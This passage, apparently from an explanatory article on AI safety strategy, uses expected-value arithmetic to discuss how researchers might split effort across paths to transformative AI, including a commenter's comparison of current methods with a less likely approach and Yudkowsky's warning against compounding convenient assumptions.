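Dividing effort among many paths can also waste it. A researcher who spends a third of each year on each of three unrelated problems may never learn enough to contribute to any of them. One person may achieve almost nothing in the first year of work on a problem and a great deal in the fifth. But in a large group, each additional person usually contributes less than the one before, because extra people have to take on less valuable tasks.

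The group can therefore spread its work across several paths while each member specialises in one. With the payoffs above and 100 equally skilled people, about 46 would work full time on the C plan, 32 on the robust plan and 22 on the A plan. No member would need to think their own path was the most likely.

This requires some coordination. If all 100 people chose the plan with the highest expected payoff without considering the others' choices, they would all work on the C plan. Under the square-root assumption, the hundredth person there would add about 0.03 to the expected payoff, whereas the first person on the A plan would add 0.48, or 14 times as much. Each person therefore needs to ask where one more worker would help most, which depends on what everyone else is doing.

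### When the expected path looks hopeless

Some people think the most likely path ends in disaster and that they can do very little about it. One commenter in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's pessimism argued that such people should work on less likely paths where success is more achievable.

The commenter supposed that AI built with current methods had a 75% chance of reaching a decisive level of ability first. If it did, a very capable person's work might raise the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 2%. Another approach might have only a 10% chance of getting there first, but the same work could raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 30%, because hardly anyone was trying to make that approach safe.

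| | Chance of getting there first | Improvement if it does | Overall gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current methods | 75% | 1 percentage point | 0.75 points |
| Other approach | 10% | 20 percentage points | 2 points |

Work on the less likely approach would then do more than twice as much good. The commenter acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the inputs. The advantage would disappear if that approach had less than a 3.75% chance of getting there first, or if the person could improve its outcome by less than 7.5 points.

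Another participant replied that Yudkowsky also looks for success outside the path he expects. In this participant's reading, he sees many ways events might turn out unexpectedly well, each too unlikely to deserve all of someone's effort. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether any single alternative is likely enough to prepare for, and less about whether to look beyond the expected path. Someone who sees 20 alternatives, each with a 0.5% chance, might do better to build skills useful on many of them.

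Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that people who find the expected path hopeless often assume something convenient, such as that making AI safe will turn out to be easy, and then plan as if it were true. They may do this several times without keeping track of how unlikely the combination has become. Three independent assumptions with a 30% chance each have only a 2.7% chance of all being true, so a plan that needs all three would have to achieve about 37 times as much when it works to match the expected value of a plan that works on every path.

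The commenter's calculation avoids this mistake because it multiplies the 20-point improvement by the 10% chance that the other approach leads to transformative AI first. Someone who assumed that the other approach would succeed first would expect a gain of 20 points instead of two.
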